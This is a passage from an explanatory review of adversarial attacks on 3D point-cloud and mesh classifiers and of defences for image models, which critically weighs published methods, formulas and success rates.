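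On ModelNet40, the attack succeeded 99.86% of the time against PointNet and 100% against DGCNN. It succeeded 100% of the time against both on ShapeNet Part, another set of synthetic shapes, and on ScanObjectNN. These results give little support to Nampoothiry and colleagues' conclusion that topology is a weakness that earlier attacks overlooked. With the classification loss alone, the attack on PointNet succeeded 99.19% of the time. Adding the topological term without the geometric one gave 99.09%, so the topological term did not help fool the model.

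The formula as printed also conflicts with the attack's aim of changing the topology. It minimises the squared difference between the old and new topology, which would keep them similar. Nampoothiry and colleagues still measured a clear change in cavities after the attack, but to link this to the misclassification, they would need to compare it with the change that an ordinary attack causes by accident.

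The evidence that people would not notice the changes is also mixed. On a measure of uneven spacing, Topo-ADV scored 0.0121, while the best of ten other attacks on PointNet scored 0.2883. A gap that large may mean the scores were calculated differently. On a measure of changes in curvature, Topo-ADV ranked third on PointNet but second to last on DGCNN.

### Attacks without access to the model

Naderi and Bajić call black-box attacks one of the field's main challenges, and judge the few that researchers have published much less effective than white-box attacks. Li and colleagues say that a realistic attack must work on unseen models and complain that most methods for improving transfer rest on trial and error, though they don't state the same judgment outright. Only five of the 22 attacks in their table of 3D methods use evolutionary, greedy or random search instead of gradients.

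A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, so estimating a full gradient by finite differences takes 6,144 queries, far fewer than for a large photograph. Input size is therefore not the obstacle to query-based attacks. The points' lack of order is a more likely obstacle, because it rules out some efficient image methods. Random sampling before classification may also make repeated queries return inconsistent answers.

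Wicker and Kwiatkowska's attack needs only a model's outputs. It picks a point from the critical set, tests whether removing it makes the correct label less likely, and deletes it if so. It repeats this until the label changes. The aim is to delete as few points as possible:

$$\min_{P'\subseteq P}\; |P|-|P'| \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(P') \neq F(P)$$

Li and colleagues list a 100% success rate for a point-deletion attack against PointNet and voxel-based networks. That figure means little without the number of points deleted, because any classifier will change its answer if enough of the object is removed.

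3DHacker uses even less information, only the label the model predicts. It adapts Boundary Attack but mixes two clouds in the frequency domain, because averaging their coordinates would ruin both shapes. SI-Adv also has a black-box version, which uses a substitute model to rank the points by sensitivity and then queries the victim model as it moves them. It takes about 20% fewer queries than two comparable image attacks.

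Naderi and colleagues have gone further with an attack that needs no model at all. It combines 14 features of the cloud to choose which points to drop. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *NoPain*, a different team from the survey's, also do without a victim or substitute classifier, but they generate new clouds:

1. An encoder turns each of the $N$ clouds in a dataset into a feature vector $y_i$.
2. The method divides a space of random noise into $N$ regions, one for each vector. A noise sample $x$ belongs to the region with the largest value of $\langle y_i, x\rangle + h_i$, and the method adjusts the numbers $h_i$ until every region receives an equal share of the noise.
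3. For each $y_i$, it checks 11 neighbouring vectors for one that points in a very different direction. Such a pair marks a sudden jump between kinds of shape.
4. It mixes the pair into $\hat{y} = \lambda_i y_i + \lambda_k y_k$, with weights that add up to 1, and a decoder turns the mixture into a point cloud.

Step 2 solves an optimal transport problem, which means finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Step 3 compares directions with a formula that gives a cosine, which can't exceed 1, but the threshold for ModelNet40 is 1.6. That threshold is presumably an angle in radians, about 92 degrees.

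On ModelNet40, the better of NoPain's two versions fooled PointNet 100% of the time, PointConv 82.8%, DGCNN 88.7% and PCT 85.7%. AdvPC and AOF attacks made for PointNet++ did much worse on the same four models, with success rates of 13–30% and 14–40%. SI-Adv was stronger, at 55–91%, and beat NoPain on PCT. NoPain took 0.026 seconds per cloud, while the others took between 6 and 52 seconds. NoPain's success rates were lower on ShapeNet Part, from 53% to 75%.

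Transfer rates depend heavily on the test. SI-Adv's transfer rate on DGCNN was 67% here, with PointNet++ as the substitute model, but 32% in the tests by Tang and colleagues, who used PointNet.

NoPain's figures are also hard to interpret because the attack counts as successful whenever the classifier no longer gives the original label, but a mixture of a chair's features and a table's may not look like a chair to a person either. The average Chamfer distances, between 0.002 and 0.003, are similar to SI-Adv's, which suggests that many shapes stay close to the original. Even without mixing, an encoder and decoder can lose details that a classifier needs. Li, Du and colleagues varied the number of neighbours and the angle threshold, but it would be more informative to decode each $y_i$ unchanged and count how many of those clouds the classifiers get wrong.

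## How do attacks on meshes work?

A mesh attack changes a surface, usually by moving its vertices without changing how they are connected. The victim model may then receive a picture of that surface, a set of points sampled from it, or the mesh itself. Papers use the term "mesh attack" for all three cases, although these cases threaten different systems and need different methods.

### Rendered meshes and image models

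A renderer turns a mesh into a picture, given the position of the camera and the lights. A differentiable renderer can also calculate how each pixel would change if a vertex moved slightly, so an attacker can trace an image model's error back to the shape of the object. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, used a renderer that works in three steps:

1. It finds the direction each triangle faces, called its normal $n$, from the cross product of two of the triangle's edges.
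2. It calculates how much light the triangle receives, $s = a + \sum_j l_j \max(d_j \cdot n,\, 0)$, and multiplies the triangle's colour by $s$. Here $a$ is the background light, and $l_j$ and $d_j$ are the brightness and direction of lamp $j$.
3. It projects the triangles onto the image and gives each pixel the colour of the nearest triangle.

The first two steps are differentiable, but the third is not smooth, because a pixel at the border of two triangles switches abruptly from one colour to the other. Differentiable renderers therefore approximate the gradient there. This renderer also ignores shadows and light reflected between surfaces.

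Suppose a white triangle receives 0.3 from background light and up to 0.7 from one lamp. If its normal points 60° away from the lamp, its brightness is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Tilting the triangle 5° towards the lamp raises its brightness to about 0.70, an increase of about 13 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. If the triangle is small, moving one vertex very slightly is enough to tilt it that much. This is consistent with the altered meshes, which changed most on sharply curved parts near the camera.

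Xiao and colleagues attacked image classifiers by changing a mesh before rendering it. Their attack minimises the classifier's loss for a chosen wrong class plus a penalty that keeps the change smooth. They rendered objects from seven classes, such as aeroplanes and chairs, in 72 settings each, and tried to make the classifier assign every picture to each of the other six classes. Moving the mesh's vertices succeeded 100% of the time against DenseNet and 99.8% of the time against Inception-v3, and recolouring its triangles worked about as well.

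In the same study, 49 people saw altered objects for two seconds each and chose between the true class and the attack's target class. They chose correctly in 99.29% of trials, so they did not share the network's mistake. But they may still have noticed the change, since someone who sees a dented aeroplane will still choose "aeroplane" over "bicycle".

The near-perfect success rates apply to a fixed camera and fixed lights. When Xiao and colleagues optimised a shape for five camera angles within a 15° range, the classifier assigned it the target class in 67% of new views from that range. Over a 60° range, the rate was 28%. Optimising for 15 angles raised these rates to 79% and 48%.

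The attack was also weaker when the altered shapes were rendered in Mitsuba, which simulates light more realistically. About 60% still caused some error, but few produced the intended class, so some of the effect depended on the simplified lighting. When the camera position and lighting were unknown, Xiao and colleagues estimated the camera position from the object's outline, then the lighting from its shading. They added random variation to both estimates while optimising the shape. They demonstrated this on individual scenes, including one in which an altered model rabbit made an object detector miss a nearby chair, but gave no success rate.

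### Points sampled from a mesh

Attackers who want to 3D-print an adversarial point cloud must first build a surface from it. The attack often fails after this step, because small movements of separate points become bumps and folds when triangles join the points. For the KNN and GeoA³ attacks, classifiers assigned the target class to point clouds sampled from the rebuilt surfaces in only 4–20% of attempts.

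Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud*, avoided the rebuilding step by altering the mesh directly. Their method, Mesh Attack, samples points from the triangles and gives them to a point cloud classifier. A point $p$ inside a triangle with vertices $v_1, v_2, v_3$ is a weighted average of them:

$$p = \lambda_1 v_1 + \lambda_2 v_2 + \lambda_3 v_3, \qquad \lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3 = 1$$

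The weights show how to pass the gradient back. If $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, half of the point's gradient goes to $v_1$, and each vertex adds up what it receives from the points around it. The attack combines the misclassification loss with three penalties:

- The Chamfer loss is the two-sided, averaged Chamfer distance between samples of the original and altered surfaces.
- The Laplacian loss discourages vertices that stick out from their neighbours.
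- The "edge length" loss, despite its name, depends on the angle $\theta$ between two triangles that share an edge. Its formula, $(\cos\theta + 1)^2$, gives 0 for a flat surface (180°) and 1 for a right-angled fold.

The attack also limits how far each vertex can move, but it works well only when that limit is fairly large. In tests on PointNet, the success rate was 5.5% with a limit of 0.02, 54.4% with 0.06 and 85.4% with 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments. Removing the Laplacian loss lowered the success rate at 0.1 to 74.7%, which is surprising because the loss restricts the attacker, but perhaps a smoother surface is easier to optimise.

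### The Laplacian loss on a small patch

MeshAdv and Mesh Attack both use a "Laplacian loss", but the formulas differ. If $N(i)$ is the set of vertices joined to vertex $i$ and $\Delta v_i$ is the displacement of vertex $i$, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{MeshAdv}} = \sum_i \sum_{q \in N(i)} \|\Delta v_i - \Delta v_q\|_2^2, \qquad L_{\text{Mesh Attack}} = \sum_i \Big\| v_i - \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{k \in N(i)} v_k \Big\|_2^2$$

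The first loss compares how far neighbouring vertices have moved, while the second uses only their current positions. The table gives the central vertex's contribution to each loss in a patch where it is joined to four others, which lie around it at equal distances. The patch is either flat or a pyramid with the central vertex 0.5 above the other four.

| Change to the patch | MeshAdv | Mesh Attack |
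|---|---|---|
| Flat, centre rises by 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Flat, all five vertices rise by 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pyramid, no change | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pyramid, tip drops by 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Both formulas penalise a new spike but not a movement of the whole patch. MeshAdv's loss also penalises any change to the tip of the pyramid, whereas Mesh Attack's loss falls when the tip is blunted. Minimising Mesh Attack's loss alone would round off the corners of a table or a box, and only the other penalties and the limit on movement restrain this.

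### Limiting the distortion of a surface

Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, criticised Mesh Attack for visible distortions and for surfaces that cut through themselves, which can make an object impossible to print. Their attack, ε-ISO, replaces the Chamfer penalty with one on changes in Gaussian curvature. At a vertex $v$, this is

$$K(v) = \frac{2\pi - \sum_i \theta_i}{A(v)}$$

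where the $\theta_i$ are the angles of the triangles that meet at $v$ and $A(v)$ is the area around it. Six equilateral triangles fit together flat, because their angles add up to 360°, so $K$ is 0. At the corner of a cube, the angles add up to only 270° and $K$ is positive. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube leaves $K$ at 0, because rolling bends the paper without stretching it.

The aim is to keep the length of every short curve on the surface nearly unchanged. Miao and colleagues call two surfaces ε-isometric if, for some constant $n$, every length changes by a factor between $1 - n\epsilon$ and $1 + n\epsilon$. By their theorem, the surfaces are ε-isometric whenever the curvature at every point changes by less than $\epsilon$.

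The theorem gives less protection than it seems to, because it still applies when an attacker stretches the surface. A flat sheet stretched to twice its length has curvature 0 before and after, and the definition allows the doubling because $n$ can be as large as necessary. The curvature penalty still discourages spikes and dents, but other penalties have to prevent stretching.

ε-ISO did better than the earlier attacks. The table shows targeted success rates on ModelNet40 for points sampled from the final mesh. The KNN and GeoA³ figures come from earlier work, and those in the last two columns come from tests by Miao and colleagues.

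| Victim model | KNN | GeoA³ | Mesh Attack, original tests | Mesh Attack, rerun | ε-ISO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 14.8% | 19.7% | 90.2% | 88.1% | 98.5% |
| PointNet++ | 6.2% | 11.2% | 98.0% | 94.8% | 99.6% |
| DGCNN | 4.2% | 8.2% | 59.4% | 66.8% | 84.2% |

On PointNet, ε-ISO changed the curvature about a twelfth as much as Mesh Attack did, which is unsurprising because ε-ISO minimises curvature change. Its smaller Chamfer distance (0.0031 compared with 0.0054) is better evidence that it distorts the mesh less, since only Mesh Attack minimises Chamfer distance directly.

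To prepare the shapes for printing, Miao and colleagues also made them robust to rotation. They searched for the rotations that weaken the attack most and optimised against those, whereas the usual method averages the loss over random rotations. Their method raised the success rate on PointNet from 76.2% to 82.5%, but with both methods the Chamfer distance was more than twice that of the basic attack.

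They then printed and scanned 50 objects made with each method. The scans fooled PointNet at rates of 80.12% and 72.36%, close to the digital results. A rate counted over 50 objects would be a multiple of 2%, so these figures probably average several samples from each scan. Zhang and colleagues had printed 15 of their own objects, all of which had succeeded digitally, and 12 still worked after printing. Nobody printed both attacks under the same conditions, so these tests can't show which one survives printing better.

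### Networks that read the mesh

Some classifiers take a mesh's vertices and their connections as input. Zhang and colleagues tested one of these, MeshNet, which works with a mesh's triangles, on meshes they had made to fool point cloud models. Its accuracy fell from 91.92% to between 25% and 31%, although the attack did not use MeshNet. Part of the fall may be due to a difference in data, because the 91.92% figure is for ModelNet40 and the attack used a version of that dataset with rebuilt meshes.

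Belder, Yefet and colleagues (2022), in *RandomWalks for Adversarial Meshes*, attacked mesh classifiers through their outputs. They built on *MeshWalker* (2020), a classifier that starts at one vertex, moves repeatedly to a random neighbour, and predicts a class from the places it passes. It averages several walks, because one that covers only a camel's legs could just as well be on a horse. The attack has three steps:

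1. The attacker gives the victim model every mesh in a training set and records the probabilities it returns.
2. The attacker trains a copy, similar in design to MeshWalker, to return the same probabilities.
3. The attacker takes a random walk on the mesh to be altered and moves each vertex on it by 0.01 times its gradient in the copy. The attacker repeats this with new walks until the copy gives a wrong answer.

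The attack lowered the accuracy of four mesh networks from 92–99.7% to 10–18%, whereas randomly moving 30% of the vertices lowered it by at most 0.3 percentage points. The attack is black-box, but it needs the victim network's full output probabilities for the meshes that network was trained on, which an outsider might not have.

Belder and colleagues report that their attack reduces MeshNet's accuracy to 12.0%, which they present as an improvement on the 25.5% achieved by Mesh Attack. They describe Mesh Attack as white-box, but Zhang and colleagues, who developed it, had no access to MeshNet during their attack, so the comparison favours the newer method.

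In a test, 79 people judged that the original and altered meshes belonged to the same class in 69% of cases. They agreed with the network's mistake in 4% and found one mesh noisier than the other in 27%. Objects with straight edges, such as scissors, looked worse than animals.

### Spectral attacks on meshes

Attackers can describe a mesh, like a point cloud, using patterns that range from smooth to rapidly varying. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, a number that is larger the faster the pattern varies. The eigenvalues depend only on distances along the surface, so they hardly change when a modelled horse lifts a leg.

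Rampini, Pestarini and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Spectral Adversarial Attacks for Deformable Shapes*, used this to make a universal perturbation. Adding one fixed pattern, as with images, does not work when meshes have different numbers of vertices. Rampini and colleagues therefore searched for one list of relative changes $\rho$ to the eigenvalues of several shapes:

$$\min_{\rho,\,\alpha_i}\; \sum_i \|\sigma(X_i)(1+\rho) - \sigma(X_i + \Phi_i\alpha_i)\|_2^2 + c\,A(X_i,\alpha_i)$$

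Here $\sigma(X_i)$ lists the first 60 eigenvalues of shape $X_i$, $\Phi_i\alpha_i$ is a smooth deformation built from 20 low-frequency patterns, and $A$ falls as the classifier gets closer to an error. If an entry of $\rho$ is 0.01, the target for the corresponding eigenvalue is 1% above its original value in every shape, for example 50.5 instead of 50 in one and 40.4 instead of 40 in another.

The attack targeted PointNet and ChebyNet, a network that takes meshes as input. It succeeded 91.7–100% of the time on groups of 15 animal or human face shapes from the same class. On new faces, the same $\rho$ fooled PointNet 80.8% of the time and ChebyNet 49.2%. The attack is less convenient than a universal image pattern because the attacker must run an optimisation to find a deformation for each new shape. Rampini and colleagues also found no single perturbation that worked on both animals and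 faces.

Stolik, Lang and Avidan (2022), in *SAGA*, attacked an autoencoder, so the goal was a wrong shape instead of a wrong label. As in the frequency attacks on point clouds, the attacker writes the vertex positions as $V = \Phi A$, with patterns $\Phi$ and coefficients $A$. The attack changes only the first $k$ rows of $A$, those for the lowest frequencies, and minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\hat{v}_i - t_i\|_2^2 + L_{reg}$$

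where $\hat{v}_i$ is a vertex of the autoencoder's output and $t_i$ the matching vertex of the target shape. $L_{reg}$ limits visible damage to the input. It includes a Laplacian loss that compares each vertex's offset from its neighbours before and after the attack, so an unchanged pyramid costs nothing. One set of patterns serves all the shapes in a dataset, which avoids recalculating them for each mesh.

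With animal meshes, a separate classifier labelled 67% of the outputs as the target species and 82.5% as something other than the original species, so it labelled about one in six as neither the original nor the target. With faces, both figures were above 99%, probably because human faces differ much less in shape than a cow and a leopard do.

An attack on a classifier doesn't necessarily work on an autoencoder. When Stolik and colleagues ran Rampini and colleagues' attack separately on each animal, 86% of the altered meshes fooled the classifier. After the meshes passed through the autoencoder, only 1.6% did.

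They also trained a detector to recognise SAGA's altered meshes. It was right about half the time, no better than guessing, but it was tested on classes missing from its training data. A detector trained on those classes might do better, and the result does not show whether people would notice the changes.

### Why do the surveys say so little about meshes?

The surveys by Li and colleagues and by Naderi and Bajić devote little space to meshes. This is partly because Naderi and Bajić cover only point clouds, and Li and colleagues split mesh attacks between two halves of their survey. Mesh attacks were also scarce compared with point cloud attacks.

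One possible reason is that few systems in use read meshes directly. LiDAR and depth cameras produce point clouds, and Zhang and colleagues describe meshes as common in graphics and design but neglected in computer vision. Nampoothiry and colleagues call point cloud networks the dominant approach to understanding 3D shapes. Stolik and colleagues write that mesh networks are widely deployed, and mention medicine, robotics and cars, but they cite research networks as support, not specific products. Nobody seems to have counted deployments, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. The explanation also doesn't account for the neglect of MeshAdv or ε-ISO, which attack models that take images or point clouds as input.

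Recent work fits the same explanation. There are few mesh attacks from 2025 and 2026, and most of those use a mesh to fool an image model:

- *SABER* (2025) places an adversarial mesh beside a vehicle to mislead camera-based detectors.
- *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) tests a defence against adversarial patches on the textures of meshes.

Recent work also studies shape in representations other than meshes. In *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025) optimise flat outlines instead of surfaces. *3D FaceShell* (2026) reviews attacks on point clouds and on two newer ways of storing a scene: neural radiance fields, which keep it in a network's parameters, and Gaussian splatting, which builds it from many small blurred blobs.

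Another possible reason is that researchers have no agreed measure of how similar two 3D objects look to people. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2021 that this would hold back research on both point clouds and meshes, and later results support their concern. In Belder and colleagues' study, altered flamingos had larger ℓ2 changes than altered scissors for two of three networks, yet people found the scissors noisier. Rampini and colleagues found that smoother deformations can have a larger ℓ2 norm but distort the curvature less, and concluded that the norm is probably a poor guide to what people notice.

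With no standard measure, papers on mesh attacks have used curvature, Chamfer distance and a detector's accuracy, among others, which makes the attacks hard to rank. But point clouds have the same problem, and Naderi and Bajić still list 27 popular attacks on them. The lack of a standard measure is therefore a better explanation for why mesh results are hard to compare than for why there are so few of them.

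## Which defences for image models have held up?

Most defences for image models have failed against attacks designed with the defence in mind. Adversarial training is the main exception, although it protects only some images. Certified defences also hold because they come with a proof, but the proofs cover only very small changes to the image. Defences that clean up the image or try to detect an attack have the worst record.

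### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the network while it is learning and trains it on the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack, usually PGD, on a training image $x$ with correct label $y$. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the average loss on the attacked images. Each training step needs new attacks because the old ones may no longer fool the updated network.

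The earlier linear classifier shows why this can reduce accuracy on clean images. It had 1,000 weights of ±0.01, and changing each pixel by 0.031 lowered its score by 0.31, enough to overturn a score of 0.2. Suppose 100 of the pixels supply 0.08 of that score, and training sets the other 900 weights to zero. The attacker can now lower the remaining 0.08 by only 100 × 0.01 × 0.031, or 0.031, so the label stays the same. But the classifier no longer uses the other 900 pixels, which would have helped it classify clean images.

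Defenders can adjust this balance with a loss called TRADES:

$$L(f(x),y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, and KL measures how much an attack changes them. A larger $\beta$ favours robustness over clean accuracy.

Papers seldom report how much clean accuracy robust models give up. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates this loss for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. The table gives average results for three of its four tests.

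| Test set and budget | Clean accuracy of robust models | Gap to an ordinary model of similar design | Gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

The gap between adversarially trained models and ordinary models of similar design is the better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, since the best ordinary models may also have better designs or more training data. This estimate is still rough because about half of the comparisons use a related network instead of the same one. When only identical networks are compared, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points.

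Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. One-step attacks take much less. Akhtar and colleagues describe a method by Wong and colleagues that reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six minutes, while a PGD version took ten hours to reach similar results.

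However, one-step training can fail suddenly, leaving a network that resists the one-step attack but not stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs succeeded and averaged 50.45% on CIFAR-10 with a small network, less than half a percentage point above earlier fast methods. A multi-step method that used several times as much computation still did better.

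The protection also depends on the type of attack used in training. Akhtar and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks remain vulnerable to attacks constrained by other norms.

### Cleaning the image or detecting the attack

Cleaning defences try to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the image. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail, which may remove some of the perturbation. Defense-GAN replaces the input with the closest image that a generator trained to produce clean images can make. Defenders can also combine several transformations at random, but Akhtar and colleagues note that this noticeably reduces accuracy on clean images.

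Diffusion purification first adds random noise $\eta$ to the image:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\eta$$

Diffusion purification adds noise to the input image, and a diffusion model then removes it step by step. As $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0, noise replaces more of the picture. There must be enough noise to remove the perturbation, but not so much that the object disappears. The classifier needs no retraining, and the defender doesn't have to know which attack to expect.

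Detectors try to flag adversarial images without changing them. Some compare the input with its reconstruction, while others look for unusual patterns of activity inside the network. An attacker who knows about the detector can add its output to the loss and search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors in 2017, largely in this way. Akhtar and colleagues found that detection had become less popular by 2021, possibly because the methods were ad hoc.

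### Defences that hide their gradients

Many defences appeared to work only because they deprived attackers of a useful gradient. An early example is defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's probabilities instead of plain labels. The defender divides the logits by a "temperature", for example 100, during training but not in use, so the logits in use are about 100 times as large as they would otherwise be. A lead of 3 for one class over another becomes a lead of 300, which makes the other class's probability about $10^{-130}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient vanishes too.

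The paper that introduced defensive distillation reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defence had made adversarial examples harder to find but had not removed them. Carlini and Wagner raised the success rate to 100% by computing their loss from the logits, which still had useful gradients.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The other two defences used adversarial training.

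Their main technique deals with a cleaning step $T$ that has no useful derivative. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but when calculating the gradient, pretends that $T$ leaves the image unchanged:

$$\nabla_x L\big(F(T(x))\big) \approx \nabla_z L\big(F(z)\big)\Big|_{z=T(x)}$$

Suppose $T$ rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1. A pixel at 0.43 becomes 0.4, and a slight increase makes no difference, so the true gradient is zero. An attacker using the substitute gradient keeps raising the pixel anyway. At 0.46 it rounds to 0.5, so the defence more than triples the perturbation, from 0.03 to 0.1, before it reaches the classifier.

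This approximation works best when $T(x)$ is close to $x$, as it is for a good purifier, which must leave clean images almost unchanged. If $T$ alters the image more, the attacker can instead train a differentiable network to imitate $T$. If the defence is random, the attacker must also average the gradient over many random draws.

Diffusion purification is random and takes many steps, so computing its exact gradient takes a lot of memory. Evaluations may therefore use weaker attacks, which can make the defence look stronger than it is. In 2023, Lee and Kim tested DiffPure, a well-known purifier, by calculating gradients through a shortened version of the process and averaging them. Their attack reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 71% to about 47%.

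For the same reason, RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation on each input, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) proposes a purifier that doesn't need a trained generative model, and reports robust accuracy roughly level with the best methods that use no extra data. But its comparison uses AutoAttack, which can't rule out hidden gradients on its own.

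AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even deterministic defences. The table shows four cases from RobustBench in which researchers added a component to an adversarially trained network. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal features, and the neural ODE block is meant to return slightly altered features to a stable point.

| Addition and test set | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, strongest known attack |
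|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, newer network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, older network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the addition seemed to help until someone tried a better attack and found the new network slightly less robust than the original. The better attack on MeanSparse used the substitute gradient described above. For the neural ODE block, attackers made adversarial examples on the original network and transferred them to the new one. Bunzel nevertheless ranks MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, because VanillaBench uses only AutoAttack scores.

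### Certified defences

For the linear classifier, the proof behind a certified defence is easy. The score can fall by at most the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the label is safe if the score is higher than that. For a deep network, one approach calculates the range of values that each unit could take, layer by layer. These ranges widen quickly, so the defender has to train the network to keep them narrow, which greatly reduces its accuracy. One such network on RobustBench has a proven accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its measured accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so the proven figure is close to the true one. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

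Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, so it is easier to use on large networks. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and returns the classifier's most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the standard guarantee in 2019.

Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, with $p > \tfrac12$. Moving the image by an ℓ2 distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to this movement separates the winning class from the rest. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, that boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original image. After the move, the winning class has probability

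$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as

$$r < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For example, if $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90% of noisy copies get the label "cat", then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and the radius $R$ is 0.64. In practice, the defender has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

A radius of 0.64 is small by the standards of ℓ∞ attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. The certificate therefore covers a uniform change of just under 3 levels out of 255. For an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels, it covers less than half a level. Adding more noise increases $\sigma$ but also lowers $p$, because the object becomes harder to recognise.

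Akhtar and colleagues describe other versions of smoothing that certify against rotations or against patches of a given size. Most certificates still apply to only one type of change.

### The best scores in late 2026

The highest robust accuracies come from adversarially trained networks:

| Test set | Budget (ℓ∞) | Network | Parameters | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | About 365 million | 73.71% |
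| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | ViT-g | About 1 billion | 71.0% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network, which also classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly. RobustBench gives a robust accuracy of 44.04% for the network from Mądry and colleagues, so robust accuracy rose by about 30 points in six years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the Bartoldson network in first place. In July 2026, Bunzel found no model on RobustBench from after 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may just have stopped submitting models.

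The CIFAR-100 score, also from RobustBench, is much lower even though the image size and attack budget are the same. With 100 classes instead of 10, an attacker has many more similar classes to choose from.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported the ImageNet score in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. It beat the previous record by 11.4 points and appears to be the highest published so far. They measured it on 5,000 images, so the random error is about one point either way. The score is not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 score because its perturbation budget is half as large.

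Wang and colleagues limited computation by training mostly on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a test on a smaller network, shrinking the images cut computation to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points. Their largest training set had over a billion images from the web, with captions instead of class labels. They turned each caption into a training target using the text encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions.

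### How far can more computing power go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much further adversarial training could improve on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For perfect synthetic images, their formula for the loss is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. With more parameters and images, the first two terms shrink towards zero but $E$ remains. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

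According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for its training budget, and a network less than a third of its size then beat it by about one point with the same amount of computation. But reaching the 90% level would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best network used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 25,000 H100 chips about 3,000 years.

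The limit of 90% may come partly from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong, and GPT-4 classified them too. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some of these seemed to show a different one. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

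The agreement is close, but three researchers are a small sample, and they also misread some of the images before the attack. The prediction extrapolates a trend across nine orders of magnitude for one family of networks. It is good evidence that scaling this method is impractical, but weaker evidence that no other method could do better.

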